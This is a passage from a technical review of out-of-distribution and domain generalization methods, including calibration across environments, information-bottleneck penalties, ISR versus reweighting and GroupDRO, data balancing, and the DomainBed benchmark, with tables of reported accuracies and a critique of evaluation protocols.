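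Chen and colleagues present their theorem as the first theoretical justification for the distribution-matching algorithms that practitioners use, but it supports those algorithms only loosely. The proof is about IFM. CORAL differs from IFM in that it doesn't require orthogonal directions, trains the classifier at the same time, and matches all environments together. The last difference is the most serious because the proof relies on fresh environments in every round. On the digits, only IFM, the algorithm with the guarantee, would have failed. It is also unclear how much success there is to explain, because CORAL is ahead of ERM in DomainBed's published averages but behind it in a rerun by Chen and Seghouane.

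### Calibration in every environment

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 90% of the examples it gives a 90% probability belong to the class. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposes requiring calibration in each training environment separately. Suppose that, of the patients with a predicted risk of 90%, 85% are ill at one hospital and 95% at another. The classifier then probably relies on something whose relationship to illness differs between the hospitals, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays.

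The Gaussian model makes this precise. Let a linear classifier predict log-odds of s = w_c·z_c + w_s·z_e, with equally common classes. In environment e, the score s has mean y m_e and variance v_e, so the true log-odds given s are (2m_e/v_e)s. The classifier is calibrated only if m_e = v_e/2. Written out, this condition is

w_s·μ_e − ½ w_sᵀΣ_e w_s = ½ w_cᵀΣ_c w_c − w_c·μ_c,

where Σ_e and Σ_c are the covariances of the spurious and invariant features. The right-hand side is the same in every environment, while the left-hand side generally changes unless w_s is zero. Each environment adds one more equation for the same weights, until w_s = 0 is the only solution.

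For example, suppose an invariant feature z_c has mean y in both environments, and a spurious feature z_e has mean y in the first environment and y/2 in the second, all with variance 1. The best classifier for the first environment predicts log-odds of 2z_c + 2z_e. It is calibrated there, but in the second environment only 84% of the examples with a predicted probability of 90% belong to the predicted class. A classifier that predicts log-odds of 2z_c is calibrated in both.

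Wald and colleagues prove that a linear classifier gives no weight to spurious features if it is calibrated in more than 2d_s training environments in general position, a condition that randomly chosen environments satisfy with probability one. With 100 spurious dimensions (d_s = 100), the result requires 201 environments, about twice as many as IRM and ISR-Mean need, but it allows arbitrary spurious covariances. With too few environments, calibration fails to exclude the same combinations of spurious features as IRM, such as the sum of two features when that sum has the same mean and variance in every environment.

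Calibration alone also doesn't make a classifier useful. A classifier that assigns every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated if that average is the same at all hospitals, so calibration has to be combined with a measure of accuracy.

A second theorem covers regression when the distribution of the target's causes also changes, as when smoking is more common among one hospital's patients. Calibration then forces the model to use the correct coefficients for the causes and ignore the spurious features. This requires more than max(d_c + 2, d_s) environments, where d_c is the number of causal features. ISR-Regression can't handle this kind of shift.

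### Recalibrating a finished model

Wald and colleagues suggest three ways to use the idea: choosing among trained models by their average calibration error over the training domains, adding a calibration penalty to the training loss, or recalibrating a model after training. To recalibrate, they use a robust form of isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function from the model's scores to probabilities.

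They tested these methods on Colored MNIST and on four datasets from WILDS, a public benchmark of real-world distribution shifts. They report that training or adjusting models to be calibrated across domains significantly improved performance on unseen WILDS domains.

The theorem doesn't explain such a gain from recalibrating a finished model. The guarantee concerns the classifier's weights, and isotonic regression leaves them unchanged. In a two-class task, a strictly increasing function keeps the examples in the same order, so it can affect accuracy only by moving the threshold between the classes. Where the fitted function is flat, it gives the same score to examples that the model had scored differently. A model that relied on X-ray markings will still rely on them after recalibration. Better accuracy would therefore show that the threshold was in the wrong place, and would be little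 evidence of invariance. Refitting the last layer, by comparison, can at least change which features the classifier uses.

*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) treats calibration as a goal in itself and aims for reliable confidence on new domains. Temperature scaling divides an example's class scores by a positive number, so it never changes which class scores highest. The paper's error bound is useful mainly when the new domain resembles a mixture of the training domains.

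### Penalizing the variance of the output

Information-bottleneck methods address a property of many benchmarks, that the invariant features completely determine the label. For example, a person who labels a photograph of a cow looks at the animal, so its shape determines the label. In the Gaussian model, by contrast, the invariant features leave some doubt about the label, which the spurious features can reduce. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that both ERM and IRM can fail when the invariant features determine the label, however many training environments there are.

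Suppose the label equals an invariant feature x₁, which is 0 or 1, and a spurious feature x₂ agrees with x₁ most of the time. A classifier that predicts 1 whenever 2x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5 makes no errors when both features are 0 or 1. It is therefore optimal in every training environment when the loss counts errors, so it satisfies the IRM constraint. It also stays correct if the features agree more or less often than in training. But if x₂ takes a new value, such as 3, the classifier predicts 1 even when x₁ is 0.

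The information-bottleneck principle selects the simplest of the classifiers that predict equally well, where simplicity means low entropy of the output. In the example, 2x₁ + x₂ takes four values, while a score based on x₁ alone takes two and is just as accurate. Entropy is difficult to minimize directly, so Ahuja and colleagues penalize the variance of the output, which gives an upper bound on it. They minimize

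Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ)‖² + γ Var(Φ) ],

where Φ is the network's output, R^e is the loss in environment e, and the gradient is taken at w = 1. The middle term is the usual IRM penalty. The full objective is called IB-IRM, and the version with λ = 0 is IB-ERM.

The guarantee for IB-ERM requires the invariant features to determine the label, except for random labelling errors that occur at the same rate in every environment. It also requires the spurious features to be a linear function of the invariant ones plus noise, so using the spurious features adds noise to the output without improving accuracy. The theorem sets no minimum number of environments, because this noise distinguishes the spurious features even within a single one. New environments may contain unfamiliar values of the spurious features, but not of the invariant ones. Ahuja and colleagues prove that if unfamiliar invariant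 values are allowed and a gap separates the training classes, no deterministic algorithm can succeed in every new environment, because several boundaries fit the training data equally well.

If the spurious features carry extra information about the label, IB-ERM can fail, and may even select a spurious feature because that feature is simpler. The IRM penalty is needed in this case. Ahuja and colleagues prove a guarantee for IB-IRM in regression, but the guarantee again requires more than 2d environments for d-dimensional data. They recommend IB-IRM when it is unknown which case applies, because it has a guarantee in both.

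The variance penalty can also speed up learning. In the two-feature example, ERM trained by gradient descent eventually stops using x₂, but very slowly. When x₁ and x₂ agree 90% of the time, IB-ERM reduces the ratio of x₂'s weight to x₁'s weight to 0.001. After the same training time, ERM's ratio is still at least 0.09.

### Scores for IB-ERM and IB-IRM

On the artificial cows-and-camels problem, the results partly match the theory. With three training environments, IB-ERM and IB-IRM had error rates of 0.00, compared with 0.42 for ERM and 0.45 for IRM. With six, IB-ERM's error was 0.02, but IB-IRM's rose to 0.43, although the theorem covers both methods. Presumably the optimization did not reach the solution the theorem describes.

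Ahuja and colleagues also trained whole networks on four image datasets. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, digit determines the label | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Colored MNIST, noisy labels | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| TerraIncognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO (objects in photographs) | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

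As predicted, the variance penalty helps on the version of Colored MNIST where the digit determines the label, and the IRM penalty helps on the version where colour adds information. With noisy labels, IB-ERM scores 50.2%, which is well above ERM but no better than guessing between two classes.

TerraIncognita is the only one of the two photograph datasets that belongs to DomainBed. Ahuja and colleagues expected IB-ERM to do well on it because they assumed that the people who labelled the animals did not rely on the background. None of these experiments fits a classifier to frozen features. The closest is the earlier test that applied ISR to networks trained with IB-ERM and IB-IRM.

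### The TerraIncognita rerun

In 2026, Chen and Seghouane reran 13 existing methods with a pretrained ResNet-50. On TerraIncognita, they measured 50.3% accuracy for IB-ERM and 49.0% for ERM. They list IB-ERM's published accuracy as 56.4%, but their results for the four camera locations suggest that the published and rerun figures measure different things, so the gap may not be a failed replication.

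| Method | L100 | L38 | L43 | L46 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, published DomainBed score | 49.8 | 42.1 | 56.9 | 35.7 | 46.1 |
| ERM, rerun | 52.4 | 47.4 | 55.4 | 40.8 | 49.0 |
| IB-ERM, rerun | 56.5 | 47.7 | 58.5 | 38.4 | 50.3 |
| IB-IRM, rerun | 45.3 | 36.8 | 51.7 | 37.5 | 42.8 |

Ahuja and colleagues report an ERM score of 49.8 ± 4.4, the same score and error margin that DomainBed published for location L100 alone. Their 56.4% for IB-ERM, which Chen and Seghouane placed in the column for averages, is therefore probably also a score for L100. If so, the rerun reproduced it almost exactly, at 56.5%.

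IB-ERM's advantage over ERM was smaller in the rerun. On L100, it led by 4.1 points, compared with 6.6 as published. Averaged over all four locations, the lead was 1.3 points, and on L46 IB-ERM did worse than ERM.

IB-IRM did much worse. It scored 45.3% on L100 in the rerun, compared with the published 54.1%, and its average was 6.2 points below ERM's. So although IB-IRM has a guarantee in both cases, it was the less reliable of the two methods on photographs.

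The training protocols may explain part of this. Chen and Seghouane gave every ResNet-50 model the same batch size, dropout, label smoothing and 5,000 training steps, whereas DomainBed's standard protocol searches over hyperparameters. They describe no separate tuning of the bottleneck and IRM penalties, and Ahuja and colleagues themselves suggest that IB-IRM needs better tuning.

The other three datasets in the rerun give little support to either method. IB-ERM scored lower than ERM on PACS (82.9% against 84.1%), OfficeHome (65.6% against 67.1%) and VLCS (74.3% against 74.5%). IB-IRM scored 1.9 points higher than ERM on VLCS, but 2.1 points lower on PACS and 9.0 points lower on OfficeHome.

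### A basis shared across domains

Chen and Seghouane ran these comparisons to evaluate their own method, which uses covariance differently from IFM and ISR-Cov. They assume that the feature covariances of all domains have the same eigenvectors, called common principal components, and differ only in the variance along each.

CPCNet compresses the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 to 256 and computes a covariance matrix for each domain in the current batch. Three optimization steps, built into the network as layers, then estimate a basis in which all these matrices are close to diagonal. A penalty on the off-diagonal entries pushes the network to learn features for which such a basis exists. The network uses the compressed features, expressed in this shared basis, to set how much to scale and shift each of the original 2,048 features before the final linear classifier. Unlike DARE, CPCNet does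 not whiten the features, and it does not remove any directions.

A batch contains only 32 images per domain, so a 256 × 256 covariance matrix estimated from it has a rank of at most 31. A second version, PP-CPCNet, avoids this by learning the basis without computing covariances. It concentrates the spread of the features in the leading directions.

Chen and Seghouane don't prove anything about how many training environments the method needs or how accurate it is in an unseen domain. Their evidence for the method is the benchmark scores below, which are in percent and were all obtained with a ResNet-50.

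| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, rerun | 84.1 | 74.5 | 67.1 | 49.0 | 68.7 |
| CPCNet | 85.5 | 75.9 | 69.3 | 47.4 | 69.5 |
| PP-CPCNet | 85.1 | 75.3 | 69.1 | 47.5 | 69.2 |

CPCNet's average lead of 0.8 points is probably overstated. Chen and Seghouane tried 24 combinations of compressed size and number of steps, and apparently picked the best one using the same accuracies they report, since its 69.5% is also their headline result. The mean over all 24 is 68.8%, practically the same as ERM. They also compare only the complete network with ERM, so any gain could come from the added scaling and shifting layers rather than the shared basis. Their scores reach up to 77.2% on average with larger, newer networks, but they report no ERM rerun with those networks.

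### When the mixing is not linear

Ahuja and colleagues point out that if the mixing is non-linear, a method must recover the underlying features before it can look for an invariant linear classifier. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) attempts this with invariant causal representation learning, which aims to predict the label from its causes. According to Ahuja and colleagues, the recovery step requires strong assumptions about how all the underlying features, including spurious ones, depend on one another.

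## Comparison with reweighting and balanced data on subpopulation shifts

ISR improved worst-group accuracy on ERM features by up to 33 points, but the classifiers it replaced were trained without environment labels. Reweighting and GroupDRO use the same labels as ISR, and reweighting needs no new algorithm, so judging what the theory adds in practice requires comparing ISR with these methods.

### Which labels each method uses

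On Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a class label and an environment label together identify the group, so ISR uses the same training labels as GroupDRO.

| Method | Labels on the training set | What the group labels on the validation set are for |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Class | Choosing the stopping epoch |
| Reweighting by group, GroupDRO | Class and environment | Choosing the stopping epoch and other settings |
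| ISR on ERM features | Class and environment | Choosing the network's stopping epoch |
| DFR | Class | Fitting the last layer and choosing its penalty |

ISR-Mean compares examples of only one class, so in principle it needs environment labels only for that class. DFR needs a validation set with enough examples of the smallest group.

### ISR against reweighting and GroupDRO

Wang and colleagues (2022) compared ISR with each network's original classifier. Comparing their results across training methods instead shows how ISR performs against methods that use the same information. The figures are worst-group accuracy in percent.

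| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, then ISR-Cov | 82.5 | 79.7 | 74.2 |
| Reweighting | 87.7 | 84.4 | 64.7 |
| GroupDRO | 90.8 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| GroupDRO, then the better ISR algorithm | 91.0 | 91.0 | 79.0 |

Reweighting alone beat ERM with ISR-Cov by about 5 points on both image datasets. On MultiNLI, reweighting scored below ERM with ISR-Cov and slightly below plain ERM. GroupDRO beat ERM with ISR-Cov on all three datasets, by 4 to 8 points.

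Adding ISR to GroupDRO gained 0.2 points on Waterbirds, 2.7 on CelebA and 0.5 on MultiNLI. The CelebA gain is about five times its standard error over the ten seeds, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Reweighting followed by ISR-Mean also beat GroupDRO alone on CelebA, reaching 90.1%.

The experiment on CLIP's frozen features is a cleaner comparison, because differences in network training can't affect the results. Reweighting alone raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by almost 30 points over ordinary linear probing, ISR-Mean alone raised it by about 19, and the two together raised it by 32. The two methods mostly correct the same error, and reweighting corrects more of it.

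### Balancing the training data

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested how well balancing the training data works on its own. They either reweighted the data, drawing examples from small groups more often, or subsampled it, discarding examples from larger groups until every group was the size of the smallest. They also used both methods to balance classes instead of groups, which requires no attribute labels.

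The team compared these four baselines with ERM, GroupDRO and Just Train Twice (JTT), which briefly trains one network and then trains a second with many copies of the examples the first misclassified. They tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for each method and dataset, and ran each setting five times. They chose the setting and the epoch by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives test worst-group accuracy in percent, and the last column gives the average when they chose by overall validation accuracy instead.

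| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, chosen without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| JTT | No | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Reweighting by class | No | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Subsampling by class | No | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 45.2 |
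| Reweighting by group | Yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Subsampling by group | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Among the methods that use group labels in training, only the differences on MultiNLI were statistically significant. Elsewhere, balancing matched GroupDRO.

Balancing works on Waterbirds because the shortcut comes from the group proportions. In the training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of the birds on land. Making the groups equal in size brings both shares to 50%, so the background alone no longer predicts the label.

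Subsampling by group reached 89.1% on Waterbirds with 224 of the 4,795 training images, 56 from each of four groups. On CelebA it used about 3% of the images. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the remaining data. DFR's results favour the second explanation, since features learned from the full training set gave better scores than fine-tuning on a small balanced set alone.

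MultiNLI is the exception. Negation words appear in only about 7% of its training pairs, so a model has to learn other features for most of its predictions. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic in this case, because it discards most of the data to remove a mild correlation. GroupDRO, which keeps adjusting the weights during training, led the balancing methods by more than 8 points. ERM with ISR-Cov, at 74.2%, also beat every balancing method in the table. This is the strongest result for ISR on ERM features, although GroupDRO scored higher.

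### How much depends on the ERM baseline

The ERM scores in the two papers differ greatly, even though both fine-tuned the same pretrained networks. The scores in *Change is Hard*, a large benchmark study from 2023, fall between them. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of ERM in percent.

| ERM as trained by | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
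| Wang and colleagues | 62.9 | 46.4 | 66.0 |
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard* | 69.1 | 62.6 | 66.8 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 |

On Waterbirds, the most heavily tuned ERM beat ERM with ISR-Cov by 3 points, and on CelebA the two tied at 79.7%. Much of ISR's apparent gain on photographs could therefore come from correcting poorly tuned networks, but Wang and colleagues did not test ISR on ERM networks tuned over as wide a range as the most heavily tuned ERM. On MultiNLI, ERM scores vary by less than 2 points, so a weak baseline can't explain the 8-point gain from ISR-Cov.

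### Why reweighting needs regularization

Reweighting and subsampling behave differently in a model that can fit every training example. Without regularization, logistic regression on separable data converges to the classifier with the widest margin. This classifier depends on which examples are closest to the boundary, not on how they are weighted, so reweighting has no effect in the limit. Subsampling can change the boundary by removing some of those examples.

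The deep networks behaved similarly. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with little weight decay and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting by group, 10.3 for GroupDRO and 1.5 for subsampling by group. The same issue arises in last-layer refits. If a network fits its training set perfectly, its frozen training features are linearly separable, so a reweighted classifier trained on them needs a penalty or early stopping.

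*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that subsampling the groups to equal size lowers the worst-group error of a maximum-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails. In such data, a larger group tends to contain more extreme examples, which affect the position of the boundary.

Early stopping makes reweighting more like subsampling, because the network sees the rare examples repeatedly but never sees some of the common ones. After k random draws with replacement from a group of N examples, the expected number of different examples seen is N(1 − (1 − 1/N)^k). On Waterbirds, the best group-reweighted model stopped training after three epochs. By then it had seen each waterbird on land about 64 times on average, but had missed about a third of the landbirds on land.

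The resemblance is weaker on CelebA than Idrissi and colleagues suggest. They estimate that the best model saw 44% of the majority examples in three epochs, but their formula gives roughly that figure after one epoch. According to their list of settings, the model stopped after about six epochs, and by then it would have seen nearly all the majority examples.

### Early stopping as a use of group labels

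Choosing the epoch by worst-group validation accuracy selects the network for the same quantity that the benchmark reports. On Waterbirds, 50 settings and 360 epochs give up to 18,000 combinations per method. Many of the resulting networks fit even the rarest training group perfectly, so training accuracy distinguishes them poorly. Their accuracy on new examples from that group varies widely, and it often peaks early in training and then declines. A few hundred labelled validation images are enough to find a good combination.

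In the last two columns of the table by Idrissi and colleagues, ERM averaged 73.5% with group labels only in validation, while GroupDRO averaged 65.6% with group labels only in training. Group labels on the smaller validation sets therefore helped more than group labels on the whole training sets, at least when models without validation group labels were chosen by overall accuracy.

In the ISR experiments, the original ERM classifier also benefited from stopping based on group labels in the validation set. The comparison within each row is therefore fair to ERM, but neither score measures performance without those labels.

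### Twelve datasets and four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues tested whether these findings extend beyond the standard datasets. They describe an input x by its core features x_core, which determine the label, and an attribute a, such as the background. Bayes' rule then gives

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] · [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] · P(y).

The first factor stays the same between training and test, while the other two can change. This leads to four basic kinds of shift:

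- Spurious correlation: an attribute goes with a particular label in training but not in the test.
- Attribute imbalance: some attribute values are much rarer than others in training.
- Class imbalance: some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- Attribute generalization: some attribute values in the test never occur in training.

Attribute generalization is the subpopulation shift closest to domain generalization, because the test data contain attributes absent from the training data. One dataset for it tests animal and object classifiers on images with swapped backgrounds.

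The study covers 12 datasets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. For each of 20 algorithms, the team tried 16 random hyperparameter settings and reran the best one with three seeds, training over 10,000 models in all. The algorithms included IRM but not ISR or DARE.

A method tuned to succeed on Waterbirds is tuned to an extreme case, because label and attribute are unusually dependent in that dataset. Yang and colleagues measured this dependence with normalized mutual information, which is 0 when label and attribute are independent and 1 when each determines the other. It was 0.67 on Waterbirds and at most 0.13 on the other datasets where they could measure it. On MultiNLI, which they count as a case of attribute imbalance, it was 0.04.

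To find out which stage benefits from balancing, the team balanced the data either while training the features or while fitting the classifier. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

| Kind of shift | Balancing while training the features | Balancing while fitting the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
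| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing the classifier helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance, which agrees with the work on last-layer refits. Neither kind of balancing helped with attribute generalization, where the test attributes are unseen in training. The other algorithms brought little improvement on attribute imbalance and almost none on attribute generalization.

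Yang and colleagues also conclude that ERM's features are good enough only for some shifts, because balancing during feature learning helped with attribute imbalance. That gain was 1.1 points, which is weak evidence for the conclusion. Their averages should also be treated with caution, because the summary tables don't match the detailed results on three datasets. For ERM on clinical notes, for example, the summary gives 83.1% and the detailed table gives a worst-group accuracy of 18.7%. The averages may therefore mix different measures.

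### IRM with the same labels

The table uses the detailed results to compare IRM with simpler methods when all of them have group labels. It gives worst-group accuracy in percent for eight datasets, omitting the three with conflicting scores and one without attribute labels. The team chose each method's model by its worst-group accuracy on the test set, so all the scores are optimistic.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Reweighting | GroupDRO | DFR |
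|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 74.5 | 86.9 | 78.6 | 91.0 |
| CelebA | 62.6 | 63.0 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 | 63.2 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 69.6 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 | 63.6 | 68.8 | 76.0 | 68.5 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 82.6 | 83.0 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.4 |
| NICO++ (objects in varied settings) | 37.6 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 37.8 | 23.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.9 | 67.7 | 71.6 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
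| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 50.2 | 34.4 | 75.7 | 74.5 | 71.7 |

Reweighting beat IRM on all eight datasets, by 2 to 41 points. IRM beat ERM on four and lost to it on the other four. MMD, which matches feature distributions across environments, was more erratic, reaching 83.9% on Waterbirds but only 24.4% on CelebA, far below ERM.

These results show that IRM makes worse use of the same labels than reweighting does. They don't contradict IRM's theorem, because the theorem requires more environments than spurious dimensions and the datasets here have between two and eight attribute values. The team also trained whole networks, where IRM's objective is hard to optimize.

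DFR's results depend strongly on the dataset. It was best on Waterbirds and CelebA, the two datasets that helped make it known, but scored 14 points below ERM on NICO++, which has 60 classes and only 25 validation images for each combination of class and attribute.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Idrissi and colleagues measured large losses without group labels in validation, partly because they used overall accuracy to choose the model. Yang and colleagues compared 14 criteria for choosing a model without attribute labels. They measured how far each fell short of the best possible stopping point, averaged over many training methods.

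| Criterion | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CheXpert | All 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | −0.8 | −5.0 | −1.9 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | −7.2 | −18.6 | −3.7 | −30.9 | −10.2 |

Stopping training at the highest worst-class accuracy lost only 2.4 points on average. On CelebA, the hardest group, blond men, belongs to the rarer class, so a model that classifies blond people poorly also has low worst-class accuracy.

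The criterion looks better on Waterbirds than it would if the validation data resembled the training set. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced, so a model that fails on waterbirds on land loses accuracy on the whole waterbird class. If the validation set had the training set's proportions, the same failure would barely affect that accuracy. The criterion itself needs no attribute labels, but the Waterbirds validation set was built using them.

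DFR also does worse without attribute labels. When Yang and colleagues withheld them all, DFR could balance only the classes in the validation set. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell just 2 points, to 89.0%, because balancing the classes there also balances the groups. On CelebA, where it doesn't, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.4% to 73.7%. GroupDRO lost about 21 points on CelebA without attribute labels but none on CheXpert, where class imbalance is the main problem.

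### Costs of a higher worst-group score

Methods that raise worst-group accuracy often make other measures worse. On CelebA, Yang and colleagues found that GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%, but precision on the worst class (the share of predictions of that class that are correct) fell from 76.4% to 61.5%. On CheXpert, reweighting lowered worst-class precision from 37.6% to 28.2% and increased the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 8.6 to 20.9 points. False alarms matter in medicine, so the model with the highest worst-group accuracy may not be the best one to use.

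Better pretraining can also reduce the need for any special method. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same vision transformer on Waterbirds after supervised pretraining on three image collections of increasing size. ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 51.2% to 69.9% and then 82.7%, while DFR's rose from 80.4% to 87.2% and then 87.5%, so DFR's advantage shrank from 29 points to 5. On CheXpert, DFR's advantage stayed above 20 points with every collection, perhaps because features learned from everyday photographs are of little use on X-rays.

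The study did not examine wrong class or attribute labels. These errors could matter most in the smallest groups, where a few images can shift the score by several points.

### The case for ISR as an addition

Wang and colleagues present ISR as low-compute post-processing for a trained network. It needs only an eigendecomposition and a linear fit, whereas GroupDRO requires retraining the network. But reweighting the last layer takes about as little compute as ISR, and it worked better on CLIP's features. ISR is therefore most useful as an addition to reweighting, where it gained 5.6 points on CelebA, 3.1 on MultiNLI and 1.0 on Waterbirds.

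ISR can also work with partial labels. In the Waterbirds test with 10% of the environment labels, ISR-Mean used labels for only about 480 training images, but choosing the stopping epoch required the group labels of all 1,199 validation images. In the work by Kirichenko and colleagues, DFR scored almost 20 points higher with validation labels alone. ISR's advantage with few labels would be clearer in a test that gave every method the same small total number of labels, including those used for validation.

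The best theoretical argument for ISR is that reweighting can't correct some shifts at all. In the Gaussian model, suppose the classes are equally common and the environments equally large. Every combination of label and environment then already has the same number of examples, so reweighting gives the same classifier as ERM. The spurious features still predict the label within each environment, and ERM uses them. With enough environments, ISR-Mean finds and removes them.

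## Tuned empirical risk minimization on benchmarks with unseen domains

Reweighting loses much of its advantage when the test domain is absent from training, because nobody can balance that domain's groups in advance. On benchmarks that hold out a whole domain, the main baseline for judging a specialized method is ERM, which is much stronger than the literature before 2020 suggested.

### The DomainBed protocol

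By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty domain generalization algorithms but had evaluated them with different networks, datasets and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare such algorithms under equal conditions. Its first release had nine algorithms and seven datasets: PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita, DomainNet and two datasets of handwritten digits, Rotated MNIST and Colored MNIST. Rotated MNIST rotates the digits by a different angle in each domain, and Colored MNIST colours them so that the relation between colour and label changes between domains.

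For each algorithm and held-out domain, the team drew 20 random hyperparameter settings and trained a network with each. They used 80% of every domain for training or final evaluation and 20% for choosing among the settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so the standard errors include chance variation from the search. In total, they trained 45,900 networks. Except on the digits, every algorithm fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with the same random crops, flips and colour changes.

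DomainBed's ERM differs slightly from plain ERM because it takes the same number of images from every training domain at each step, as Gupta and Sethi describe. It therefore corresponds to the reweighted ERM in the comparison with DARE on frozen features.

### Three rules for choosing a model

In ordinary machine learning, one picks the hyperparameters that do best on validation data resembling the test data. Domain generalization has no such data, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete. They compared three rules:

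- Training-domain validation pools the validation images of all training domains and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation holds out each training domain in turn, averages the accuracies on the held-out domains, and retrains on all training domains with the best setting. It assumes that training and test domains are draws from one distribution over domains.
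- The test-domain oracle picks the model with the highest accuracy on validation images from the test domain. It needs data that a real user would lack, so the team treats it as a diagnostic and not as a valid benchmark. They allowed each algorithm 20 looks at these images, one per setting, and no early stopping.

The table gives average accuracy in percent under each rule. The columns for five datasets leave out the digits.

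| Algorithm | Training-domain, all seven | Training-domain, five | Leave-one-out, all seven | Leave-one-out, five | Oracle, all seven | Oracle, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 62.9 | 68.9 | 65.3 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 61.2 | 69.2 | 63.2 |
| GroupDRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 60.6 | 68.4 | 63.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 63.8 | 69.1 | 65.6 |

No algorithm in the study, including the five not shown here, beat ERM's seven-dataset average by more than one point under any rule.

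Colored MNIST shows how much the model selection rule matters for invariance methods. Under training-domain validation, all nine algorithms scored between 51.5% and 52.0%. With oracle selection, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. Models that use colour score higher on validation images from the training domains, so training-domain validation does not select the models in which IRM has learned to ignore colour. The same problem affects any method that gives up a spurious feature, because doing so lowers accuracy in the training domains.

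IRM's lead over ERM with the oracle comes entirely from this dataset. On the five datasets without digits, IRM was 2.1 points behind.

### Scores and spreads by dataset

The next table gives accuracy in percent under training-domain validation, with standard errors over the three repetitions.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 0.1 | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.7 ± 0.1 |
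| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 97.9 ± 0.0 | 98.1 ± 0.0 | 98.1 ± 0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 78.1 ± 0.0 | 77.2 ± 0.6 | 77.7 ± 0.5 |
| PACS | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 84.1 ± 0.4 | 86.0 ± 0.2 |
| OfficeHome | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 66.6 ± 1.0 | 66.9 ± 0.3 | 68.6 ± 0.4 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 47.9 ± 0.7 | 47.0 ± 0.3 | 46.4 ± 0.8 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 35.7 ± 1.9 | 33.7 ± 0.2 | 41.8 ± 0.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give no standard errors for the averages. If the errors on the seven datasets are independent, the 0.2-point difference between CORAL and ERM has a standard error of about 0.2, so it is no evidence that CORAL is better.

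IRM and GroupDRO score lower than ERM mainly because of DomainNet, where IRM scored 5.5 points below ERM and GroupDRO 7.5 points below. On the other four photograph and drawing datasets, IRM's average was 0.2 points below ERM's and GroupDRO's was 0.7 points below.

### How unequal tuning had produced gains

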